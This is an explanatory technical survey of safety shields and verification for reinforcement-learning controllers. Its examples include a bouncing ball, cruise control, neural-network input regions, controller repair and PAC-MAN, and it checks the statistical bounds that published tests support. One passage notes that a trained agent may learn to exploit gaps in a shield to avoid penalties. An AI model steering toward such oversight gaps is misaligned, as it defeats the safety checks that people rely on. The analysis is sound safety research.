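The agent's task is to keep a ball bouncing. The ball starts at rest, 7 to 10 metres up, and keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed at each bounce. The agent chooses ten times a second whether to hit it from above. Each hit carries a one-point penalty and works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and not already falling faster than 4 metres per second. The unsafe state is a "dead" ball, one within a centimetre of the ground with a speed of at most 1 metre per second. Once the ball no longer rises to 4 metres, the agent can't hit it effectively, even though it will keep bouncing for a while, so a shield has to act well before the ball is dead.

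The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, and the grid divides the height-velocity plane into square cells. A side length of 0.02 gives 900,000 cells, and 0.01 gives 3.6 million.

The ball is a hybrid system, one that combines smooth motion with sudden jumps, here at each bounce and hit. Determining exactly which cells can lead to which is hard for such systems. An algorithm can do it for the ball, but may take doubly exponential time, and the problem is undecidable for motion that involves trigonometric functions. The method goes back to the master's thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022). Brorholt first tried to work out the ball's moves with computer algebra, but the software produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

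### Sampling the moves between cells

For each cell and each action, the program does the following:

1. It places n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes nᵏ points in k dimensions.
2. From each point, it simulates the action until the agent's next decision.
3. It records the cell in which each simulation ends.

With n = 4, a cell of the ball's grid has 16 points, so the coarser grid takes about 29 million short simulations. The program can treat random effects as an extra dimension to sample. If the worst outcome is known, it can simulate only that outcome, which for the ball is the bounce that loses the most speed. Brorholt and colleagues call this sampling approach the "barbaric method", a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

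Sampling can miss moves between cells. Suppose one step takes x to 3x and cells have length 1. The cell [0, 1) then spreads over [0, 3), which covers three cells. With n = 2, the sample points lie at 0 and just below 1, and they land in the first and third cells. The program never records the middle cell, although a third of the starting cell leads there. If the middle cell is unsafe, the shield may allow a step that it should block. With n = 3, the extra point at 0.5 lands at 1.5, so the program records the move. In general, neighbouring points are 1/(n − 1) of a cell apart, so a narrower strip of bad starting states can fit between them and go unsampled.

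Every recorded move is one that the system can make, but the record can be incomplete. If moves are missing, the environment in the safety game has too few moves available, and the agent's winning region can be too large. The region contains every cell that the cautious computation would prove safe, but it can also contain undetermined and losing cells. The theorem that transfers a safe strategy from the cells to the concrete system requires the complete set of moves, so it no longer applies.

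A negative verdict is still reliable. If the agent loses when some of the environment's moves are missing, it also loses when they are all included, so sampling more points on the same grid cannot reverse the verdict.

### A million runs with a random agent

Brorholt and colleagues test each shield for 10⁶ episodes with an agent that picks actions at random, while the shield corrects the unsafe ones. They prefer a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would then rarely need correction. For comparison, they compute a second shield with JuliaReach, a tool that calculates sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state. These sets can be too large but never too small, so the second shield is proven safe.

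| Cell size | Method | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no violation |
| 0.02 | sampling, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | no violation |
| 0.01 | sampling, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no violation |
| 0.01 | sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | no violation |
| 0.01 | sampling, n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | no violation |
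| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no safe strategy from the start |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | proved safe |

The shields with n = 8 also had no violations. At cell size 0.01, the proof takes about 130 times as long as sampling with n = 4. The two shields largely agree, though the proved one is slightly stricter. At cell size 0.02, JuliaReach finds no safe strategy. The ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach because its equations of motion are linear.

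In the cruise-control example, a car has to follow another closely without crashing, and in the oil-pump example, a controller has to keep the volume in a tank between two limits. On the coarsest grids, with cell sizes of 1 and 0.2, even n = 2 left no safe strategy from the initial state. Halving the cell size made a safe strategy possible in both cases. The cruise-control grid then had 1.5 million cells and took 13 to 36 minutes, depending on n. The oil-pump grid had 1.1 million and took between 32 minutes and 5 hours 23 minutes. None of these shields allowed a violation in the test.

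### What a million clean runs prove

If each run has a violation probability p, the chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). Setting this equal to the permitted error and solving for p gives the bound

p ≤ ln(1/error) / N.

At 95% confidence, the numerator of the bound, ln(1/0.05), is almost exactly 3, hence the name "rule of three". UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for the modelling tool that ran many of these experiments, gives an example in which 30 clean runs bound the probability by 0.1. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6, so a million clean runs bound the violation probability by 0.0000046, which means the shielded random agent is safe in at least 99.9995% of runs.

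Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for the cruise control, the oil pump and a voltage converter. For the ball, however, they report 99.9999%, which would take more than 4.6 million clean runs; the test as described supports 99.9995%. The paper mentions no larger test for the ball, and the instructions published with its code do not explain the difference. They may have used ten million runs and rounded the result down, or they may have taken one in a million as the bound because there were a million runs. A million clean runs support that bound with only 63% confidence.

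The bound also applies only to a single run of the ball, which in the thesis lasts 120 seconds, or about 1,200 decisions. A day contains 720 such runs, so if the risk in each were at the bound of 0.0000046, the risk for the day would be about 0.33%.

### One agent and all the others

The test measures the violation probability under one policy, the random agent's, whereas the shield allows a vast number of policies. A random agent would take far too long to try every long sequence of actions. Suppose the shield fails only after 40 particular choices in a row, all made where it allows both actions. From any given moment, a random agent makes those choices with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. A million runs contain about 1.2 billion possible starting moments, so the chance that the sequence ever occurs in the test is about 0.1%, but an agent that has learned the sequence could follow it in every run.

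Learning may well lead an agent towards such gaps, as it led the cart towards the edge. Each hit lowers the agent's score, so a trained agent delays hitting the ball for as long as the shield allows.

One remedy is to test the trained agent as well. In the thesis, no shielded agent ever let the ball stop bouncing. This is the right test for a policy about to be used, but it must be repeated whenever the policy changes. A harsher test would train an agent to break the shield by rewarding it for every violation. Even that would give no bound for all policies, since the training might fail to find an existing gap in the shield.

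The thesis also reports how much the ball's shield restricts the agent. When an agent never chooses to hit the ball, the shield overrules 5.8% of its decisions, and the ball is hit 69 times per run. Agents that trained under the shield for 12,000 runs needed only 37 hits. Agents that trained equally long without a shield, with a penalty of 1,000 points per dead ball, needed 40, and the ball still died about once in 167 runs. Adding the shield to those agents after training raised the number of hits to 64. So the shield requires no extra hits here if the agent trains with it from the start, but many if it is added later. The cruise-control results are similar, with a cost of 6,912 for an agent trained under the shield and 11,371 for one that received it after training.

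### Why missing moves may do little harm

Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons for expecting their shields to work. The first is that sampling can find nearly all the moves between cells. They drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated one random action from each, and checked whether the program had already recorded the resulting move. With n = 3 and cells no larger than 1, it had done so in more than 99% of cases.

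A figure of 99% would not be reassuring by itself, because an agent that makes 1,200 decisions could meet a dozen unrecorded moves in every run. The second reason explains why the shield may still work: the moves are between cells, and a grid often tolerates small errors. If even one sample point reaches an unsafe cell, the shield blocks the action for the whole starting cell, including the many states where it would have been harmless. A missing move therefore does damage only if it leads to an unsafe cell and no recorded move for that cell and action does. In the thesis, shields built with 16 and 256 sample points per cell differ in 88 of 520,000 cells. Brorholt worries that such gaps could allow violations, but hopes that the grid is conservative enough to make up for them.

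The test found an unsafe run for the ball with n = 2 and cell size 0.02. The voltage converter is a DC-DC boost converter that raises 10 volts to 15, and the shield must keep the output within half a volt of that target.

| Cell size | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 310,000 | no violation | initial state unsafe | initial state unsafe |
| 0.02 | 1.7 million | no violation | no violation | no violation |
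| 0.01 | 7.0 million | no violation | no violation | no violation |

On the coarsest grid, the crudest sampling (n = 2) produces a shield that passes the test, but better sampling (n = 3 and n = 4) produces no usable shield. The n = 2 shield exists only because its sample points missed some moves that were found with n = 3 and n = 4. The moves found with those values are real, so a game with the complete set of moves would also be lost from the initial state, and safety cannot be proved on this grid.

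The converter is probably not the cause, since the finer grids do yield shields. Large cells allow sequences of moves that no single trajectory could make, because the environment may pick a new concrete state in each cell. The initial cell is then most likely undetermined, and the game conservatively treats it as losing. With n = 2, the errors from an overly strict grid and overly lenient sampling cancelled out.

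A clean test is therefore no evidence that the sampled moves are complete or nearly complete. The bound from the million runs is still valid because it does not depend on how the shield was built. In effect, the n = 2 shield accepts an undetermined cell on statistical evidence, which is the idea behind giving such cells a probability. But it does so by accident, since nobody chose which moves to ignore. An engineer who tried several values of n and kept whichever passed would end up with this shield. The grid with cell size 0.02 is the better choice, and with n = 2 it takes only 3 minutes 43 seconds, compared with 41 seconds.

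### Uppaal Coshy

The method has since become part of UPPAAL, as a tool described in *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025). A user writes a model, names the unsafe states and specifies a grid, and the tool computes the shield without further work on the model.

This convenience changes how the tool handles chance. In the earlier work, someone had to program each model's random effects as an extra dimension or a worst case. Coshy instead draws them from the model's own distribution and repeats each simulation m times, so it can miss rare outcomes. In a two-dimensional example called the random walk, it used n = 4 and m = 20, or 320 draws per cell and action. If an outcome has a probability of 1% from everywhere in the cell, there is a 4% chance that all the draws miss it. If its probability is 0.1%, that chance rises to 73%. The grid has 40,000 cells, so outcomes this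 rare will be missing in many of them unless a neighbouring cell has the same effect on the verdict.

Users also have to decide how the tool treats a ball whose speed leaves the range that the grid covers. The tool can count this as safe, as unsafe or as an error. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive, but any claim of safety then depends on the user's judgement about states outside the grid.

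For the ball, the tool took 218 seconds to build the shield, using 1,430,000 cells. An agent that learned under this shield then completed 10,000 runs without a safety violation, and UPPAAL gave the interval [0, 0.00053] for its violation probability at 99% confidence. The formula above gives an upper limit of 0.00046, which is smaller because UPPAAL's interval is two-sided and allows half of the permitted error at each end. The shields for all four example systems passed tests of the same size. The paper describes them as at least 99.47% safe, but the interval implies 99.947%, so the paper probably omitted a digit.

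The tool can also use the state-space transformations that worked for the point circling an obstacle. With the ball's energy in place of its height, 1,300 cells were enough, and synthesis took 5 seconds.

### Risks close to the threshold

Accepting a cell takes the fewest simulations when none of them violates safety. If a shield is to accept cells with some risk, the test must also allow for violations and decide whether their probability is above or below the decision threshold θ.

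The simplest way is to estimate the probability to within ±ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes

N ≥ ln(2/error) / (2ε²)

runs, whatever the true probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against this bound because it is wasteful. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence it requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of yes/no outcomes, needs at most 9,701. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

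With either method, the number of runs needed rises steeply as the true risk approaches the threshold θ. For example, with θ = 0.05 and 99% confidence, telling a true risk of 0.04 from θ requires an ε of at most 0.01, which takes about 26,500 runs by Hoeffding's formula. A true risk of 0.049 requires an ε of at most 0.001, which takes about 2.65 million runs. If the risk is exactly θ, no number of runs will settle whether it is above or below θ.

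A sequential test saves runs in the easy cases, because it looks at the result after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* specifies Wald's test for comparing a probability with a limit. The user first chooses an indifference region, a range around θ in which either answer is acceptable. Suppose it runs from 0.04 to 0.06. The score starts at zero. Each violation adds ln(0.06/0.04) ≈ 0.405, and each clean run subtracts ln(0.96/0.94) ≈ 0.021. If the permitted error is 1% in each direction, the test accepts the cell when the score falls to −4.6 and rejects it when the score reaches 4.6. Wald's approximations give these average lengths:

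| True risk | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 219 |
| 0.02 | 370 |
| 0.04 | 1,130 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 |
| 0.06 | 990 |
| 0.10 | 210 |

At the threshold, violations and clean runs almost cancel out in the score, so it takes many runs to reach either limit. Halving the width of the indifference region raises the average number of runs there to about 10,000. A practical shield would cap the number of runs and block the action if the test has not finished by then. Most cells it blocks for this reason have a risk near θ, where a wrong decision matters least.

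Computing an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough is unsound. Budde and colleagues show that this can push the real confidence below the stated one, because the stopping time depends on the estimate. According to their survey, UPPAAL does this with Clopper-Pearson intervals when the user doesn't set the number of runs. The tests of the ball avoid the problem because they used a number of runs fixed beforehand. Wald's test accounts for repeated checks of the data, and Budde and colleagues consider it sound if wrong answers inside the indifference region are acceptable.

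### One test per cell

The published tests start every run of the ball in the same few cells, so they provide little information about cells that the random agent seldom visits. Estimating the risk of a particular cell requires runs that start there. The formula for clean runs requires about 4,600 runs, all without a safety violation, to show at 99% confidence that the cell's risk is at most 0.001. Hoeffding's formula requires 2.65 million runs to estimate the risk to within ±0.001 at the same confidence. Both results depend on how the test picks starting states within the cell and on the policy used from then on.

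With many cells, 99% confidence for each is too little. If all 900,000 cells of the ball's grid had a risk just above 0.001, about 9,000 of them would still pass by luck. The remedy, as with the sampled transition intervals, is to divide the permitted error, here by the number of cells. This works even if the tests are not independent of each other. Each cell now needs

ln(900,000 / 0.01) / 0.001 ≈ 18,300

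clean runs. The number of cells enters only through its logarithm, so a joint statement about 900,000 cells takes just four times as many runs per cell as a statement about one. But the total is 16.5 billion runs, or 16,500 times the published test. The same correction would apply, on a small scale, to the experiments of 2023. They include 21 tests at 99% confidence, so the guaranteed confidence that all the resulting bounds hold is only 79%.

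A plan that allows no violations also rejects many good cells. A cell with a risk of 0.00001, a hundredth of the limit, has a 17% chance of at least one violation in 18,300 runs. A plan that allows one violation needs about 21,400 runs but has only a 2% chance of rejecting such a cell. The engineer has to choose the plan before the first run, because adding runs after a violation would again mean stopping at a convenient moment.

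Testing fewer cells reduces the total number of runs. Cells that a sound computation has already proved safe need no runs, and if 10,000 undetermined cells remain, each needs 13,800 clean runs, or 138 million altogether. A better grid reduces the total further. With the 1,300 cells of the energy-based grid, the joint statement requires about 11,800 clean runs per cell, or 15 million in total. That is only 15 times as many as in the test where one random agent started from the same few cells every time.

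## Input regions that a neural network verifier leaves open

The cells of the bouncing ball's grid contain states of the whole system, so testing a cell means simulating runs. When the controller is a neural network, engineers can instead divide the network's inputs, such as the distances that a robot's sensors report. The safety requirement then concerns a single decision. For example, the robot must not choose to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A cell is a region of inputs, and it is undetermined if nobody has shown whether the network ever picks the forbidden action there. Checking one point requires evaluating the network once, with no simulation.

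### How a verifier splits a region

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reduces the requirement to the sign of one number. In the simplest case, the number is the score of a permitted action minus the score of the forbidden one, so the network picks the forbidden action when it is negative.

A formal verifier computes a range that is certain to contain this number for every input in the region. If the whole range is at or above zero, the region is safe. If the whole range is below zero, every input in the region is a violation. Otherwise the verifier splits the region in two and checks each part the same way, until the parts reach a minimum size or time runs out. It leaves open any region that still has no verdict.

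A region that a verifier leaves open may be entirely safe, like an undetermined cell in a safety game. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2), and suppose the output must never be negative. The network is safe, because its output always lies between 0 and 0.2. A simple verifier bounds the two terms separately, by [0, 1] and [0, 0.8], and gets an output range of −0.8 to 1. After two rounds of halving the input range, each of the four parts still has a lower bound of −0.05, so a verifier that stopped there would leave the whole input range open. A third round proves all eight parts safe.

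Deciding whether a region contains any violation is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The answer is also crude, because a network with one tiny unsafe area gets the same "unsafe" verdict as one with many large ones. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) consider such an answer too uninformative for shielding and count the unsafe inputs instead in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. Exact counting is even harder, and the total does not show where the unsafe inputs are, which is information a shield needs.

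### Switching the shield on where safety is unproved

A shield that checks every decision takes computing time at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time with verification-guided shielding, which uses the verifier's regions to determine when the shield has to run.

Before deployment, a sampling tool sorts the input space into regions that look safe and regions that may be unsafe. Marabou, a formal verifier, then checks the regions that look safe. The method groups the remaining regions into clusters and describes them compactly, so that a program can quickly test whether an input is in one. While the robot is running, the program calls the shield only for inputs in these clusters.

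An open region counts as unsafe here, as it does in a cautious grid shield, but the consequence is milder because the network still chooses the action and the shield replaces that action only if it is dangerous. The open region therefore mainly adds computing time, as does a compact description that also covers some safe inputs.

The guarantee depends on formally checking the regions where the shield is off. Corsi and colleagues skipped that check in their robot benchmark, Mapless Navigation, and relied on sampling alone to decide where to leave the shield off.

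### What a sample of safe points shows

The sampling method, ε-ProVe, comes from *Enumerating Safe Regions*. It follows the verifier's procedure but replaces the guaranteed output range with the lowest and highest outputs at n random points. It classes a region as safe if all n points are safe, classes it as unsafe if all are violations, and splits it if the sample is mixed. Regions still undecided at the minimum size do not count as safe.

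The guarantee follows from the same calculation as for the clean runs of the ball, with random points in place of runs. If less than a share R of a region's volume is safe, n independent points are all safe with a probability below Rⁿ. A sample of n safe points therefore shows that at least a share R of the region is safe, with confidence

1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 0.99 and 99.9% confidence, Rⁿ must be at most 0.001, so n must be at least ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3, which rounds up to 688 points. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so a network with 22 inputs needs no more points per region than a network with two.

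Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and 99.9% confidence for all regions together. This takes about 3,250 points per region for up to 10,000 regions, and they used 3,500. The table shows some of their results. The reference share comes from an exact count for the first three networks and from a million random points for the others.

| Network | Safe regions | Share found safe | Time | Reference share | Reference time |
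|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, model 20 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% | 234 min |
| 2 inputs, model 56 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% | 196 min |
| 2 inputs, model 68 | 252 | 31.07% | 0.3 s | 31.72% | 210 min |
| Navigation, 22 inputs, model 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% | 0.6 s |
| Navigation, 22 inputs, model 3 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% | 0.4 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, model 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% | 0.6 s |

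On the two-input networks, ε-ProVe finds nearly all of the safe area in under a second, while the exact count takes more than three hours. On the larger networks, sampling a million random points estimates the total safe share faster than ε-ProVe, but it does not show which regions are safe.

The map labels some unsafe inputs as safe. An exact counter checked all 252 regions of model 68 and found violations in two of them, covering 0.031% and 0.0488% of their areas. The paper gives the permitted share as 0.05%, but R = 0.995 permits 0.5%, so the violating shares are about ten times smaller than the guarantee allows.

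ε-ProVe also comes with a second guarantee, that it finds most of the safe area if that area is not too scattered. This one requires R to be greater than 1 minus the volume of the smallest region allowed. One of the two faulty regions has an area of about 0.00000008, so R would have to exceed 0.99999992, which takes some 86 million points per region. The experiments were far from meeting this condition, and the good coverage in the table is an observation that the theorem does not explain. Missing some of the safe area does no harm to safety, though. It only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

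### A share of volume is not a chance of failure

As with the sliding cart, the share of a region's volume in which the network picks the forbidden action equals the chance of failure only if inputs are spread evenly over the region. The controller and its environment determine how the inputs are spread. Suppose the network picks the forbidden action only in the lowest 1% of the region's range of distances to an obstacle. A robot that drives up to the obstacle enters that 1% on every approach.

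The volume can also overstate the danger. Neighbouring laser beams usually measure similar distances, but uniform sampling draws each distance independently. Many sampled points therefore describe surroundings that no robot will meet, and violations at those points are harmless.

Experiments differ on whether the unsafe inputs a verifier finds matter in practice. *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (Marzari, 2026) describes 300 policies that learned to steer a capsule through a simulated colon with a standard algorithm. They always reached the end of the colon, yet a formal verifier found that every policy could steer upwards with the wall close above. When Marzari marked one policy's violations of the safety requirements on a colon model, many were at sharp bends, which the capsule has to pass and where steering matters most. Corsi and colleagues,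 however, report trials without collisions even though the verifier had found unsafe inputs.

Splitting the regions further answers the objection if the smaller regions allow a proof, as in the example with eight parts. Otherwise the unsafe volume shrinks, but a robot can still spend its time in what is left. Splitting is also slow with many inputs, since halving each of 22 inputs once produces 4.2 million regions. ε-ProVe allowed at most 18 successive splits in the experiments, so every region of the navigation networks kept its full width in at least four inputs. Taking more points per region has a similar limit. Reducing the permitted unsafe share to one in a million takes 6.9 million points, and these can still miss a thinner strip.

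Another response is to sample from the states the robot visits. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verifying networks by sampling, lets the user specify the input distribution. If that distribution is realistic, the same formula bounds how often violations occur among the inputs the network actually receives. However, the bound holds for only one policy, as in the tests of the ball.

*SPoRt* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It bounds the violation probability of a new policy by comparing it with a base policy that engineers have already tested. Such a comparison can work because, if the new policy never takes any action with more than c times the base policy's probability, then a run of T steps, and therefore a violation, is at most cᵀ times as likely as before. With a base risk of 0.00001 and T = 100, c = 1.05 gives a bound of about 0.0013, but c = 1.1 already gives 0.14. To keep the bound low,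 the new policy has to stay very close to the old one, or the runs have to be short.

Keeping the shield on in open regions is the best reply, because the decision then doesn't depend on how often the robot visits them. It works if the shield has a safe action available there and the regions where it is off have been proved safe. If the shield is off in regions that were only sampled, at R = 0.995, up to 0.5% of each could be unsafe, and the objection still applies to them in full.

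### Open regions as a penalty during training

Engineers can also train the network to avoid violations in these regions. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues estimate the unsafe share of a region during training and subtract it from the agent's reward. The method of collecting regions comes from *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and the use of sampling to estimate the unsafe share comes from *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023).

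When an action leads to a collision, the program defines a small box of inputs next to the state in which the agent chose it and records the action as forbidden there. It merges similar boxes, then samples random points from those that contain the unsafe state and counts how often the current network picks the forbidden action. A single collision thus also gives the robot information about nearby states, which an ordinary collision penalty would not provide.

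Marzari calculates that 6,357 points estimate the share to within ±0.05 at 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which the tests of the ball's cells could use, requires only 1,060. Sampling is fast either way. For three hand-written requirements, 10,000 points gave an average share of 76.17% in 0.06 seconds, while the exact tool took over two and a half minutes to find 76.53%.

The boxes lie around states that the agent has visited, which answers part of the objection about volume. But the points within each box are still uniform, and the thesis converts them into collisions too directly. In one navigation task, the share of sampled points at which the network chose badly was 4.5 percentage points lower for the new method than for an agent with a fixed collision penalty. Marzari multiplies this difference by 10,000 points and three requirements and reports 1,350 fewer collisions on average,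 but that figure counts sampled inputs, not observed collisions. The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the conversion, because the methods ended with similar numbers of collisions but clearly different sampled shares. Marzari concludes that collision counts contain too little information, but one would also expect this result if the share of volume predicts collisions poorly.

After training, a formal tool measured the shares again for the three hand-written requirements. With fixed obstacles, the average was 1.01% for the new method and between 1.08% and 2.93% for the four others. With moving obstacles, it was 0.03% for the new method and between 0.08% and 0.16% for the others. Training therefore reduces the violations but does not remove them. The method does not block actions or give any guarantee while the agent learns, and it can collect boxes only after collisions occur, so it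 should be used in a simulator. A policy that still has open or unsafe regions after training needs a shield or a repair.

### Repairing the controller

Checking decisions one at a time can miss a mistake whose consequences appear only several decisions later, and more sampling cannot fix this. For example, a car may already be travelling so fast that braking can no longer prevent a crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore follow the controller and its environment together over many steps in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

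Their procedure, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action per cell:

1. It starts from the permitted initial states and computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach, one step at a time.
2. If the controller's action in some box might lead to an unsafe state, it searches for another action with a safe continuation.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a continuation that is one step longer.
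4. A solver combines the changes so that each cell still has exactly one action, and the computation of reachable boxes resumes from the earliest step affected.

This largely answers the objection about visited points, because the procedure examines only boxes that enclose the states the controller and its environment can reach together. The boxes can also contain unreachable states, so the procedure may repair some cells that no real run enters. Kresse and colleagues prove that a controller returned by ReachECO is safe from all the initial states, either for a stated number of steps or forever.

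ReachECO repaired five controllers for a car that follows another car. Given only the definition of a crash and full braking as the alternative action, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the cells. Repair raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The comparison method used the same information to train the controllers for another 200,000 steps, but none of them was safe in all test runs.

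In another task, Car2D, the original controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained the proof. The simulated runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. These regions may contain rare failures or only false alarms caused by the oversized boxes, but Kresse and colleagues did not need to determine which in order to make the repair. Where a safe alternative is this quick to find, changing the action is better than estimating the probability that the old one fails.

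The repair fails, and ReachECO returns "unknown", if it finds no safe continuation from some initial state or if the necessary changes contradict each other. If the calculation of the boxes is coarse or there are too few alternative actions, this can happen even when a safe controller exists. The result contains no violation probability, so the designer has to refine the calculation, permit fewer initial states, put a shield around the controller, or test whole runs statistically and accept a risk.

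## The relative-risk shield in PAC-MAN and a warehouse

The decision threshold θ is an absolute rule for allowing actions, because it sets the same limit on risk in every state. The first probabilistic shield instead used a relative rule, which compares each action with the safest one available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues first circulated this rule in 2018 and tested it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) on the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse. Their models are finite and have no undetermined cells, but the rule could be applied to any cell with an estimated violation probability.

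### Relative and absolute thresholds

The shield first computes a value for each action, which is the lowest violation probability that any policy can still achieve after taking it. It then allows an action a if

δ · value(a) ≤ value(safest action).

The relative factor δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0, it blocks nothing. In between, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, so δ = 0.5 permits up to twice the lowest risk.

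The two rules can give opposite results, as in these two invented states with three actions each:

| Values of the three actions | Allowed at θ = 0.1 | Allowed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 | none | 0.30 and 0.40 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 | all three | 0.001 only |

Jansen and colleagues give the case in the first row as their reason for using a relative rule. In some states every action is dangerous, so an absolute threshold may block all of them. The relative rule always allows the safest action. Because that action stays available in every state, the shield does not change any V_min, so a program can compute the shield for each state separately.

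An absolute threshold needs a fallback for states where no action falls below it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent take only the safest action there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also mentions a predefined reaction such as braking or landing. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action within a fixed margin of the safest. An agent can need the fallback even if all its earlier actions passed the test. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state nine times out of ten and otherwise to a state where V_min is 0.5. Its value is 0.05, so it passes at θ = 0.1, but one time in ten the agent ends up in a state where no action passes.

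The relative rule permits different levels of risk depending on whether it compares probabilities of harm or of staying safe. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the rule with probabilities of staying safe, so an action passes if its probability is at least λ times the highest achievable one. If the safest policy has a risk of 10%, the original rule with a factor of 1/2 permits a risk of up to 20%. The restated rule permits up to 55%, because it requires only a 45% probability of staying safe, half of the safest policy's 90%. The thesis illustrates its formula with the 20% figure, which fits only the original rule.

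### Building the shield

In both test environments, the agent moves through a network of paths, which it shares with ghosts in the PAC-MAN mazes and forklifts in the warehouse. To predict their moves, Jansen and colleagues observed them in smaller layouts. They divided the agent's possible positions into zones relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south, and counted the ghost's moves separately for each zone. If a ghost turned north at a crossing in 60 of 80 observations while the agent was in a certain zone, the model gives that move a probability of 0.75. Like a cell, a zone treats many positions as one, and the 0.75 is an average over the positions that happened to occur.

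The full model of one PAC-MAN maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, because it must record which dots PAC-MAN has eaten. Dots affect the score, but in this model they do not affect how the ghosts move. Leaving them out reduces the model to about 10¹² states. This abstraction creates no undetermined cells, because all the states it merges have the same risk.

Even 10¹² states are too many for a single computation. The program therefore looks only 10 steps ahead from each decision and solves many small MDPs of about a million states each. It also ignores ghosts too far away to reach PAC-MAN within those 10 steps.

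The finite horizon saves time and limits the errors that accumulate from the learned ghost model. It also helps the shield compare actions, because in the long run the probability of a violation is often 1. If it is 1 after every action, all actions are equally risky and the relative rule allows them all. A horizon that is too short has the same effect, because the probability is then 0 for every action. For example, if ghosts need 12 steps to close a trap, a 10-step shield cannot distinguish the way into the trap from the way out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decision points.

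Another shortcut is to treat the ghosts as independent. The program computes the risk from each ghost separately and combines the results with the standard formula for independent events. This can underestimate the risk. Suppose PAC-MAN is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. It could escape either ghost alone by walking away, so the separate risks and the combined risk are all 0, even though PAC-MAN is trapped. The paper does not discuss this case.

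### Results in the mazes and the warehouse

In PAC-MAN, the agent earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 for being captured. The table gives averages over 300 training games, so they include the period when the agent was still learning.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without → with shield | Win rate without → with shield |
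|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 min | −360 → 535 | 0.04 → 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 min | −196 → 254 | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 min | −221 → −41 | 0.01 → 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 h | −129 → 340 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

On the smallest maze, the agent almost always lost without the shield and usually won with it, though a ghost still caught the shielded agent in 16% of games.

On the largest maze, the agent practically never won, with or without the shield, but the shield raised its score by 469 points. Nearly every game ended with the 500-point penalty, so the shielded agent must have collected about 840 points before a ghost caught it, after subtracting the points lost for its steps, compared with about 371 without the shield. The shield delayed capture but did not prevent it. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks 10 steps ahead cannot prevent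 encirclement for long enough to let PAC-MAN finish the maze. Treating the ghosts separately may have contributed, since that approach fails when they encircle PAC-MAN.

In the warehouse, the agent drives a forklift that collects packages and delivers them to an exit. Some corridors may be too narrow for two vehicles to pass, and the area near the exit is crowded. Here, Jansen and colleagues varied the number of crossings at which the shield was active, starting with those closest to the exit:

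| Shielded crossings | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

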